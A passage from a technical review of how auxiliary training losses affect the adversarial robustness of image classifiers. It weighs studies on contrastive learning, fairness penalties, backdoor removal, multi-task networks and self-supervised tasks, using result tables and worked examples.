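Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, attribute the higher susceptibility to the part of the loss that pushes images apart. Without labels, it also pushes an image away from others of the same class, which are called false negatives. Suppose τ is 0.5, x and x⁺ have a dot product of 0.9, and the only other image shows the same kind of animal and has a dot product of 0.8 with x. The loss is 0.60. If the encoder moves the other image until its dot product with x is zero, the loss falls to 0.15, but the separation does not help a classifier. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, about one in ten of the other images is a false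 negative.

A contrastive loss that pushes apart the embeddings of every pair of images spreads them almost evenly over a sphere. Each class then covers a wide region, and many of its images lie near the border with another class. Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push apart only images of different classes, so each class forms a tighter cluster.

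Gupta and colleagues divided the average distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 with labels and 1.19 without. They also derive the difference from the geometry of the sphere, but this is weaker evidence than the measured ratios because the derivation treats distances as proportional to areas, which is inaccurate in high dimensions.

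They then attacked ResNet50 networks that they had trained for 1,000 epochs each with almost the same image alterations. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM, l∞ size 8/255 | PGD, l2 size 0.25 | AutoAttack, l∞ size 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with labels | 95.4% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Contrastive with labels | 95.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
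| Contrastive without labels | 92.7% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |

The self-supervised network did worst under every attack, and did so on CIFAR-100 too. The FGSM results deserve little weight, because PGD at the same size of 8/255 reduced both the supervised and self-supervised networks to 0.0% accuracy. The gap is meaningful only for much smaller perturbations, where the networks still have some robustness.

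Tight clusters do not explain everything either. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy gave higher accuracy than supervised contrastive learning in five of the six attack settings.

Published ImageNet models help separate the effect of training without labels from the effect of repelling images from one another. Under AutoAttack with an l∞ perturbation size of only 0.25/255, a supervised ResNet50 kept 16.16% accuracy. SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, kept 4.41%. SwAV, which has no contrastive loss but also forces an even spread, kept 10.81%. BYOL, which uses neither labels nor repulsion between images, kept 17.34%. In this comparison, learning without labels was therefore not enough to reduce robustness.

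Results for DINO, another method without repulsion, are less clear. With a vision transformer, it scored higher than supervised training under the same AutoAttack setting (51.46% to 46.99%) but lower under PGD at 1/255 (14.14% to 27.53%). The models also had different training recipes.

Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain the lower robustness. On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, a supervised network and a contrastive one called CVRL had similar accuracy on ordinary clips, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the supervised network's accuracy fell to 12.6% and CVRL's to 3.7%.

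The strongest evidence for the proposed cause is an experiment by Gupta and colleagues. They modified SimCLR so that it no longer repels images whose features are already very similar, since these probably belong to the same class. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features become more reliable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 92.7% to 93.5%.

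Gupta and colleagues did not measure a Lipschitz constant, and their explanation does not require the encoder to have a larger one. Points on the sphere are at most 2 apart. Given the distances that Huster and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, the separation bound would rarely require a constant above 2/4.58, or about 0.44, even if the encoder sent two images of different classes to opposite sides of the sphere. Near-duplicates of the same class could require a larger constant. But even without a larger constant, a wide class with images close to its border has small margins, which shrink the certified radius.

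The contrastive loss here is also the only loss training the encoder during pretraining, and training for classification comes afterwards, so it is not an auxiliary loss in the usual sense. A classification loss applied to the encoder at the same time would pull examples of each class together and could offset the repulsion. Other researchers who added a self-supervised task alongside the main loss found that robustness improved.

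### Fairness penalties

A fairness penalty does act at the same time as the main loss. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied one that encourages a classifier to make errors at the same rate in every group. If L is the average loss over all the data and Lₐ the loss for group a, training minimises

L + λ × the sum of |Lₐ − L| over all groups.

The penalty has no head of its own. It trains every weight of the classifier, including those in the classification head.

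Their theorem concerns a classifier with one input and two equally common classes, which also serve as the groups. Both classes follow bell curves. The first has mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1, while the second has a higher mean μ₊ and a larger standard deviation K. The classifier predicts the second class whenever the input exceeds a threshold θ. Equal error rates require

θ = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K + 1).

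Tran and colleagues proved that the ordinary threshold, which is the most accurate, lies between this fair threshold and the one most robust to attack. The result holds when the attack is small enough and K is not too large. The figures below come from their formulas, with means of −1 and 1 and K = 2.

| | Most accurate threshold | Fair threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Error rate in the narrow class | 10.8% | 25.2% |
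| Error rate in the wide class | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| Overall error rate | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Average distance to the threshold | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Inputs that are correct until a change of 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.5% |

At first, more inputs from the wide class fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The fair classifier evens out the error rates by moving the threshold towards the centre of the narrow class, where many inputs lie close together, so a small attack can push more inputs across it. Of all thresholds between the two means, the fair one has the smallest average distance to the inputs.

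Full equality doesn't require an extreme penalty. In the theorem, the threshold reaches the fair position once λ exceeds (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is one third in this example. Below that value, the threshold moves steadily towards the fair position as λ grows.

A threshold classifier can use the score x − θ, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every θ. The penalty moves the decision boundary into a denser region without making this function steeper, so an added loss can weaken robustness without raising the Lipschitz constant.

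Tran and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks, using CIFAR-10, FMNIST (small images of clothing) and UTK-Face (face photographs labeled by ethnicity and age). As λ rose, group error rates became more equal, but overall errors increased and the estimated distance to the boundary fell sharply. They attacked a VGG-13 network trained on the ethnicity task using RFGSM, which takes a random step before an FGSM step. Boundary errors, meaning correct predictions that an attack changes, were up to 9% larger in the fair networks.

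The attack results are more convincing than the distance estimates. The distance to a deep network's decision boundary is hard to measure, so Tran and colleagues used the gap between the network's two highest softmax probabilities. Rescaling the logits changes this gap but does not move the boundary. With two classes, dividing logits of 2 and 0 by 4 reduces the gap from 0.76 to 0.24. A fairness penalty that only made the network less confident would therefore appear to shorten the distance. The attack results are also limited, because RFGSM takes only one gradient step and could miss adversarial examples in the more confident ordinary network.

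When the fairness penalty was combined with adversarial training, training against larger attacks increased the estimated distance to the decision boundary, and strengthening the penalty reduced it again.

Part of the harm depends on the main loss. Cross-entropy gives a very large loss to an input far on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few such inputs can dominate a group's average and pull the boundary a long way. Tran and colleagues replaced it with the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1. In their tests, fair classifiers trained with the ramp loss made fewer errors under attack than those trained with unbounded losses.

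### Backdoors and watermarks

A backdoor comes closer to requiring a steep function. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to classify ordinary images normally but to predict the chosen class whenever the trigger appears. In many attacks, the backdoor objective uses the same classification loss and head as the main task, so it trains all the classifier's weights.

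The separation bound gives a rough idea of the steepness this needs. A common trigger for CIFAR-10 covers 3 × 3 pixels, or 27 colour values. If values range from 0 to 1, the l2 size of the change is at most √27, or about 5.2. Suppose the logit for an image's correct class is 10 above the logit for the attacker's class, and the trigger makes it 10 below. The difference between the two logits changes by 20, so the Lipschitz constant of that difference must be at least 20/5.2, or about 3.8.

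This is a weak requirement. The trigger covers less than 1% of the image but can completely change the pixels beneath it, and 5.2 is about ten times the l2 attack size of 0.5 that researchers often use on CIFAR-10. A network could respond to such a trigger and still resist ordinary attacks of size 0.5, but a fainter trigger would require a steeper function.

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examined where sensitivity lies inside a network. A channel is one of the feature maps a convolutional layer produces, and the function from the input image to a channel has its own Lipschitz constant. Zheng and colleagues bounded this constant by multiplying the norm of the channel's weights by the spectral norms of all earlier layers. They then inserted a backdoor into a ResNet-18 and measured how much each channel's output changed when they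 added the trigger to test images. Channels with a higher bound generally changed more, and in some layers a few channels stood out on both measures.

In each layer, their defence removes every channel whose weight norm is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. For example, if the average were 1 and the standard deviation 0.2, u = 3 would remove channels with norms above 1.6. The method needs no data because it uses only the weights.

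Zheng and colleagues tested deleting channels against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. On average, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. Further training on 500 clean images, a common alternative, left the average success rate at 36.07%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more varied content, the method reduced the rate from 97.47% to 1.89%.

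These results support a link between the hidden objective and a few highly sensitive channels. Deleting the channels with large bounds disabled the trigger, so they must have been relevant to it. A large bound alone could be misleading, since later layers may shrink what a channel stretches. The link was weaker for an attack that leaves the labels of the altered images unchanged. Its channels were harder to tell apart from normal ones, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that their bounds were lower than in other backdoored networks.

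Zheng and colleagues compared channels within the same backdoored network, which does not establish that the whole classifier is steeper than a clean one. They tested only ordinary accuracy and the trigger's success rate, not PGD or a similar attack, so their results do not show whether the networks had become less robust in general. A network could have one sensitive direction that matches the trigger and be no more vulnerable in any other.

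An ownership watermark can work much like a backdoor. The owner trains a network to give secret answers to a few chosen inputs, then uses those answers to prove where a copy came from. If each chosen input is an ordinary photograph with a faint mark, the network has to change its answer over a short distance, so the separation bound applies. If the inputs are abstract pictures far from any photograph, the watermark may need no extra steepness. Zheng and colleagues studied only malicious backdoors, so applying their findings to watermarks is an inference.

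### Sharing layers between tasks

Researchers can examine the shared encoder more directly in multi-task networks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks that shared different numbers of layers between tasks. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, the three tasks were to label each pixel with a type of object (segmentation) and to estimate its depth and the direction that the surface faces (its normal). The designs ranged from a separate network for each task to a single network in which all tasks shared every layer before their heads.

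Zhang and colleagues first attacked one task at a time and measured how much performance dropped on the others. They defined transferability as the average relative drop on the other tasks divided by the drop on the attacked task. A value of 0.5 means that performance on the other tasks drops, on average, half as much as on the attacked task.

| Task under attack | Separate networks | All layers shared |
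|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Sharing increased transferability by a factor of 23 for attacks on segmentation, but by a factor of less than 2 for attacks on depth. The factor of 23 is large partly because there was little damage before sharing.

Sharing an encoder can make attacks transfer more between tasks without increasing the Lipschitz constant. If two tasks use separate encoders that each stretch one input direction by a factor of 5, and the two directions are at right angles, an attack along one direction harms only one task. If both tasks instead share an encoder that stretches one direction by 5, an attack along that direction can harm both, though the constant is still 5.

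A classifier's owner cares more about how badly an attack can hurt the classifier's own task. Zhang and colleagues report this only as an average over tasks. They developed a method for attacking all the tasks at once, which balances the tasks' gradients so that no single task dominates the attack. The table shows the average relative drop in performance on NYUv2 under an l∞ attack of size 8 on the 255-step pixel scale. Networks with more sharing have fewer parameters. Drops can exceed 100% because some tasks are measured by error, which can more than double.

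| Parameters | PGD on surface normals only | PGD with balanced gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 63.83 million (separate) | 18.23% | 73.41% |
| 62.25 million | 32.54% | 100.53% |
| 61.13 million | 46.02% | 103.03% |
| 42.54 million | 45.39% | 93.88% |
| 21.28 million (all shared) | 53.36% | 88.51% |

The attacks did more damage to every network with some sharing than to the separate networks. But the damage did not grow steadily with sharing, since the balanced attack did more damage to two networks that shared very little than to the one that shared everything.

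On Tiny-Taskonomy, which has five tasks, the most damaging PGD attack caused a smaller average drop in the fully shared network (231.23%) than in the separate networks (282.01%). An attack on surface normals alone did more damage with full sharing (77.53% against 23.13%), as expected if sharing makes attacks more transferable. On this dataset, sharing therefore weakened robustness to some attacks on one task, but not to the strongest attacks overall.

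The comparison also changes both the amount of sharing and the number of parameters, since the separate networks on NYUv2 have three times as many parameters as the fully shared one. Zhang and colleagues did not relate their results to a measured Lipschitz constant. Other multi-task experiments have found that extra tasks make a network harder to attack.

### The missing direct test

A direct test of the two claims together would train the same classifier with and without an auxiliary loss, measure each version's local Lipschitz constant around the same images, and attack both versions. A short search of the literature, with emphasis on 2025 and 2026, found no study that does all three, though one may exist. Without such a study, the argument that auxiliary losses make real classifiers easier to attack by raising the constant depends on combining two separate claims, that an added loss can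 make an encoder steeper and that a steeper classifier is easier to attack if its margins do not grow proportionally.

The closest work, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), studies penalties that make a network easier to compress. Some drive most rows of a weight matrix towards zero so that engineers can delete whole units. Others concentrate the matrix's stretching in a few large singular values so that a simpler matrix can approximate it. These penalties act directly on the encoder's weights and have no targets or head, so they are added losses but not auxiliary tasks.

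Concentration in a few singular values can raise a matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, even if the weights do not grow overall. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights and equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with 400 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 20 and a spectral norm of 1. With the same Frobenius norm but only four equal nonzero singular values, each is 10, so the spectral norm is ten times larger. Barsbey and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the spectral norm that show this effect for approximate concentration too.

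They tested the idea on MNIST using a network with one hidden layer of 400 units. They added the sum of the hidden layer's singular values to the loss, weighted by α, and rescaled the layer after every training step to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. As α grew, robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the directions the layer stretches most, and they changed the hidden features more relative to the features' size, which means the added loss had made the encoder more sensitive to attack.

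The rescaling matters because the penalty would otherwise also shrink the weights. Barsbey and colleagues saw these two opposing effects in networks trained with a standard penalty on rows, which shrank the weights but concentrated them in fewer rows. The concentration eventually outweighed the shrinkage, leaving the networks less robust.

The MNIST experiment is still not a direct test, because the change in the features under attack is not the local constant of the differences between logits and does not take the margins into account. Barsbey and colleagues estimated local constants in another experiment, in which networks with two hidden layers distinguished the digits 0–4 from 5–9. For 1,000 test images, they divided the change in the encoder's output by the size of the attack. The average and maximum of these ratios rose and fell with the theoretical bound on the constant, and the bound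 had a correlation of 0.947 with the increase in loss under attack. But in that experiment they varied the rank of the layers directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

In a transfer experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on rows, froze the encoder and trained a new linear head to classify CIFAR-10. Stronger penalties in the first stage made the final classifier less robust. The harm was therefore in the encoder, whose weights both classifiers shared, and training a new head did not undo it. They found that these penalties also reduced robustness in vision transformers and adversarially trained networks.

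Two older studies each contain part of the missing test. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports much larger upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant after adversarial training on difficult images than on easy ones, but the networks differed in their training data, not their losses. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) combines an added loss with attacks and measurements of the Jacobian, though that loss aims to make the function flatter. On CIFAR-10, combining this loss with adversarial training made the norm of the Jacobian ten times smaller than in an undefended network, while adversarial training alone reduced it by a factor of three at most. The same measurements would be possible for an auxiliary task.

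A change in robustness is hard to attribute to an auxiliary loss if the classification head changes too. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* compares heads on top of an encoder, with and without a loss that limits the Lipschitz constant. The GLVQ head assigns each input to the class of the nearest stored example, or prototype. Even without the added loss, it resisted FGSM, PGD and another strong attack better than the linear and support vector heads did. The choice of head influenced robustness more than the Lipschitz loss did.

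## The case that auxiliary tasks strengthen robustness

In several experiments, networks became harder to attack when they also learned another task, such as estimating depth or recognising how an image had been rotated. There are two possible reasons. First, an attacker who has to harm many tasks at once must compromise between them. Second, the extra task may teach the shared encoder features that small changes to the input do not easily disturb. If the auxiliary head is removed before deployment, only the second effect can still protect the classifier.

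### The gradient of an averaged loss

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned the argument about compromise into a theorem. Their network has a shared encoder and M heads, and the joint loss is the average of the M task losses. If rᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the input, the gradient of the joint loss is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M.

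A very small l2 attack of size ε can raise the joint loss by about ε × ‖R‖, so a shorter R means a harder attack. The squared length of R is

‖R‖² = (the sum of all ‖rᵢ‖² + 2 × the sum of rᵢ·rⱼ over all pairs) / M².

Suppose the tasks' gradients are independent, each with a mean of zero and an average squared length of σ². The average dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their means, which is zero here, so the dot products between different gradients add nothing to the average of ‖R‖². That average is therefore Mσ²/M², or σ²/M, and the typical length of R is σ/√M. With σ = 1, this length is 1 for a single task, 0.5 for four tasks and 0.25 for 16 tasks.

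Correlated gradients cancel less. If the dot product of every pair averages ρσ², where ρ is their correlation, the typical length becomes

σ × √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

At ρ = 0.5, the length never falls below 0.71, however many tasks there are. Mao and colleagues expect most vision tasks to have correlated gradients and treat independence as an ideal case. They conclude that attacking several tasks together is harder than attacking one unless the tasks are perfectly correlated.

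The assumption of a zero mean is less secure. Mao and colleagues justify it by saying that the network has finished training. But training drives the average gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, not necessarily the average gradient with respect to the input. If all the task gradients share a mean of length m, the typical length of R cannot fall below m.

### What the averaging theorem covers

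The theorem concerns an attack on all the tasks at once. An attacker who targets only the classifier follows r₁, whose length does not depend on how many other losses are in the average.

For example, suppose two tasks have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. The best joint attack moves diagonally and raises each loss by 0.71ε. An attack along the first gradient raises the first loss by the full ε and leaves the other unchanged. Adding the second task therefore makes a joint attack less efficient, but it does not protect the first task from an attacker who targets it alone.

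The result also depends on dividing the sum of the task losses by M. Without that division, the gradient of the joint loss would have a typical length of σ√M, which is 4 for 16 tasks when σ = 1. Using the sum instead of the average doesn't change the network or its predictions, just as multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that attacks can become harder without the network becoming flatter. They took a trained segmentation network for street scenes, treated each output pixel as a task, and measured the joint gradient for random subsets of the pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The network was the same throughout, so its Lipschitz constant did not change. The gains were fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart and have less correlated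 gradients. The effect of subset size may explain why segmentation networks resist attacks better than networks that give one label to a whole image.

An auxiliary task could still shorten r₁ by changing the encoder during training. The theorem does not predict this, so evidence for it has to come from attacks that target only the main task.

### Networks trained on several vision tasks

Mao and colleagues ran such attacks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. The Cityscapes tasks were segmentation, depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. The 11 Taskonomy tasks also included finding edges and surface normals. The attacks had l∞ sizes of up to 16 on the 255-step pixel scale.

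When Mao and colleagues attacked all the tasks together, networks trained on more tasks usually did better. On Cityscapes, learning all three tasks reduced the depth error under PGD from 6.81 to 5.81. Segmentation improved much less, from 15.75 to 16.36 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 100. On Taskonomy, the joint gradient generally shrank as they added tasks, but it grew when they added depth estimation. They attribute the increase to the wide range of depth values, which leads to larger losses and gradients.

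The benefit remained when Mao and colleagues attacked only the main task. In a smaller Cityscapes network, a 100-step PGD attack of size 4 gave a depth error of 10.80 without an auxiliary task, 9.69 with segmentation as the auxiliary task and 9.74 with image reconstruction. With both, the error was 10.41, so two auxiliary tasks helped less than either one alone, although they were also given a lower weight. When segmentation was the main task, the best gain was about 1.2 points. Without an auxiliary task, that network's score fell from 48.58 on ordinary images to about 10 under attack, so a gain of this size leaves it far from robust.

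The broadest test paired each of the 11 Taskonomy tasks with each of the other ten. Under 50 steps of PGD with a size of 4, the auxiliary task improved the main task's performance in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average improvement over all pairs was 10.23%. Segmentation improved with every auxiliary task, and most of all with depth estimation, which raised its score from 13.36 to 19.32. Image reconstruction got worse with seven of the ten auxiliary tasks.

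The way Mao and colleagues chose the auxiliary weight favours the paired networks. For each pair, they tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 and kept the network that performed better under attack. They made no such selection for the single-task baseline. If auxiliary tasks had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a third two-thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The paired networks beat the baseline in 90, but selection could account for a good part of this apparent advantage.

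Auxiliary tasks also helped networks that already used adversarial training. On Cityscapes, the segmentation score improved by up to 2.40 points and the depth error by 8.4%. However, the single-task networks trained only on images from attacks on the main task, while the multi-task networks also trained on images from joint attacks. The greater variety of attacked images could explain some of the gain.

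### Rotation prediction in adversarial training

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) used an auxiliary task that needs no extra labels. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained an additional head to predict the angle. This head and the classifier's last layer took the same features as input, so the auxiliary loss trained every classifier layer except the last.

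They argue that the task encourages a network to use shape. A network may be able to recognise a zebra by its stripes, but it cannot tell from them whether the zebra is upside down. If a small attack can change textures more easily than shapes, an encoder that relies on shape should be more robust.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy under an l∞ PGD attack of size 8/255. Adversarial training alone gave 44.8%, and adding rotation prediction with λ = 0.5 raised this to 50.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps made no difference, and SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did not reveal any gradient masking. Adding rotation prediction to TRADES, a stronger baseline, gave a gain of only 1.22%.

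Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, found that the benefit depends on how the training images are attacked. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and always computed the classification loss on attacked images. They computed the rotation loss on unattacked images, images attacked through the classification loss, or images attacked through both losses, and compared the results. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD after training with attacks of size 8/255.

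| Treatment of the rotation task | Ordinary images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation task | 85.46% | 66.98% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| Unattacked images | 86.59% | 68.71% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
| Attacks on classification | 86.24% | 68.96% | 45.77% | 35.54% |
| Attacks on both losses | 84.61% | 68.61% | 48.11% | 38.76% |

Computing the auxiliary loss on unattacked images made the same network more robust to weak attacks and slightly less robust to strong ones. The harm was clearer in l2 tests. In a network trained with attacks of size 0.5, adding rotation prediction on unattacked images reduced accuracy against attacks of size 1.0 from 34.05% to 28.80%, and a larger λ reduced robustness further.

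Attacking both losses during training gave the largest gain at 8/255, 3.42 percentage points. Kucer and colleagues compare this to training against several attackers, because each attacked image has to mislead two heads. Hendrycks and colleagues also attacked both losses but reported that this was optional, because most of their improvement came from the rotation loss itself. The two studies used different networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained on all four rotations of each image instead of a random one, which may explain the disagreement.

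The benefit is not specific to rotation. When Kucer and colleagues cut images into pieces, shuffled the pieces and trained the auxiliary head to identify the arrangement, accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 was 47.57%, almost as high as with rotation.

### Other datasets as auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary task can also come from a different set of images. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022) trained a shared encoder on CIFAR-10 and a second labelled dataset, with a separate head for each. Both losses used attacked images. The two datasets need not share any classes.

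Their explanation distinguishes robust features, which remain useful under attack, from non-robust features, which predict the class only until an attacker changes them. In their simplified model, a classifier has one robust feature and many non-robust ones. For a class labelled 1, each non-robust feature has a small positive mean η. An attack that lowers every feature by λ changes this mean to η − λ, which is negative when λ is larger than η. If η is 0.02 and λ is 0.03, the mean becomes −0.01, so each of these features points to the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore leads the network to stop using them.

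If the auxiliary dataset shares these non-robust features, training the encoder on attacked images from it has the same effect as enlarging the main dataset. If the two datasets also share robust features, the auxiliary labels provide further useful training. Otherwise, the auxiliary task can do harm by directing the encoder towards features that are irrelevant to the main task.

Lee and Lee therefore sort the auxiliary images during training. If the main classifier is fairly confident about an image, they train the auxiliary head on the image's own label. Otherwise, they train the main classifier to give every class the same probability, which still discourages non-robust features but does not teach the irrelevant robust ones. The table compares this method with using all the auxiliary labels. Without an auxiliary dataset, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 48.53%.

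| Auxiliary dataset | All auxiliary labels | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.44% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48% | 50.08% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.88% | 49.48% |
| ImageNet | 50.33% | 50.78% |

Images of house numbers reduced robustness when Lee and Lee used all the images' labels. ImageNet, whose photographs most resemble CIFAR-10's, increased it. Sorting the images removed the harm and gave a small gain with every dataset. With TRADES, adding ImageNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.93% to 56.64%. These gains come from new images as well as a new task, so they do not show that another task on the same images would help as much.

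The apparent benefit depends heavily on the choice of attack. In the network without TRADES, adding ImageNet raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 6.76 percentage points, from 50.87% to 57.63%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.25 points. Mao, Hendrycks, Kucer and their colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for their main comparisons, so their gains could also shrink under a stronger attack.

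### Marginal vulnerability and the choice of partner

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as how much an attack's average damage to the joint loss changes when the attacker also targets that task. For a small attack of size ε and equal task weights, they show that this change is at most ε times the sum of the new task's average gradient length and the largest average gradient length among the existing tasks. Unlike the result for independent tasks, this limit does not shrink as the number of tasks grows.

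A simple example shows that adding a task can make the joint loss more vulnerable, which an upper limit alone cannot prove. Suppose four tasks have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their average has length 0.5, and adding a fifth such gradient reduces this to 0.45. If the fifth gradient instead has length 5, the average has length √(4 + 25)/5, or about 1.08. Any fifth gradient longer than 1.5 makes the joint loss more vulnerable, even if it is at right angles to all the others. Mao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all the gradients have the same typical length.

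Ghamizi and colleagues trained a network on five Taskonomy tasks and added them one at a time to the attack. The joint loss often became more vulnerable, mainly when they added segmentation. But gradient length also depends on the units of the loss. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the depth loss and its gradient by 100. Segmentation used cross-entropy and the other tasks used absolute error, so part of segmentation's marginal vulnerability may come from the difference in scale between these losses.

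To compare different tasks, they used the relative rise in error under attack, so an increase from 0.2 to 1.0 is a relative rise of (1.0 − 0.2)/0.2, or 4. They tested 935 combinations of tasks. Under l2 attacks, their results agreed with those of Mao and colleagues. Under l∞ attacks, especially at sizes above 4/255, additional tasks did not reliably help. With two larger ResNets, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task.

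The table gives the relative rise in error when Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, attacked only the main task, so lower numbers mean greater robustness. The two tasks had equal weights. The dataset includes two kinds of depth, one measured along the camera's line of view and the other in a straight line from the camera.

| Main task | Alone | With segmentation | With depth (view) | With depth (straight line) | With normals | With edges |
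|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.89 | – | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Depth (view) | 23.88 | 17.17 | – | 13.50 | 24.10 | 24.98 |
| Depth (straight line) | 20.15 | 15.50 | 15.08 | – | 26.00 | 22.74 |
| Surface normals | 19.02 | 12.99 | 17.76 | 17.27 | – | 17.24 |
| Edges | 81.77 | 135.4 | 171.8 | 159.7 | 138.8 | – |

Adding a partner task reduced the main task's vulnerability in nine of the 20 pairs. Surface normals benefited from every partner. Each kind of depth benefited from segmentation and from the other kind of depth, but not from normals or edges. Segmentation hardly changed, so a task that makes the joint loss more vulnerable can still be a useful partner when an attacker targets only the main task.

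The results for edges depended on the attack. Under ordinary PGD with 25 steps, the relative rise was 22.57 for edges alone and between 12.93 and 19.29 with a partner task, so every partner appeared to help. Under Auto-PGD, which did much more damage, every partner appeared to hurt.

The measure can also make a useful task look harmful, because it divides by the error on ordinary images. Suppose an auxiliary task halves the ordinary error from 0.1 to 0.05 while the error under attack stays at 0.6. The relative rise goes up from 5 to 11, even though the network performs just as well under attack and better on ordinary images. Mao and colleagues compared performance under attack directly, which may account for some of the disagreement.

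### The failure of task weights under stronger attacks

Weighting the tasks differently seemed to be an easy remedy. Ghamizi and colleagues used weights that earlier researchers had chosen to improve performance on ordinary images by keeping any one task from dominating training. The weighted networks appeared much more robust under ordinary PGD. For depth along the line of view, paired with segmentation, the relative rise in error fell from 5.74 with equal weights to 1.25 with the chosen weights.

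The benefit disappeared under adaptive attacks. With Auto-PGD, the same pair had a relative rise of 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with the chosen ones. Ghamizi and colleagues also designed an attack that reweights each task's gradient at every step according to how much that task's loss has already changed. Under this attack, the figures were 12.86 and 12.66. They conclude that the chosen weights had masked the gradients, and they consider choosing less vulnerable partner tasks the only dependable remedy.

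### Guided adversarial training

Two years later, several of the same researchers proposed a method that does adjust the weights, but during adversarial training. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds an auxiliary head to a classifier and attacks only the main task during training. For each batch, an algorithm weights the losses on ordinary and attacked images, seeking a step that reduces them all. A further penalty discourages the tasks' gradients from differing in length and direction.

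They report a headline robust accuracy of 56.21% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, but their comparison of single auxiliary tasks is more informative. One task was to tell vehicles from animals, using labels that follow directly from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The others were to predict an image's rotation and to identify the arrangement of its shuffled pieces.

| Auxiliary task | Ordinary images | Robust accuracy, main test | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
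|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 40.00% | 27.01% |
| Vehicles or animals | 73.70% | 48.38% | 40.90% | 32.54% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 21.00% | 13.82% |
| Shuffled pieces | 43.99% | 32.95% | 23.00% | 29.63% |

Only distinguishing vehicles from animals improved robustness in every test, by 0.9 to 9.29 percentage points. Rotation prediction, which had helped in the two earlier studies, halved accuracy under AutoAttack. For the shuffled-pieces task, reported accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under Auto-PGD, which is impossible on the same images with the same settings because AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD. The tests must have differed in some way, so the task's apparent gain under AutoAttack is weak evidence.

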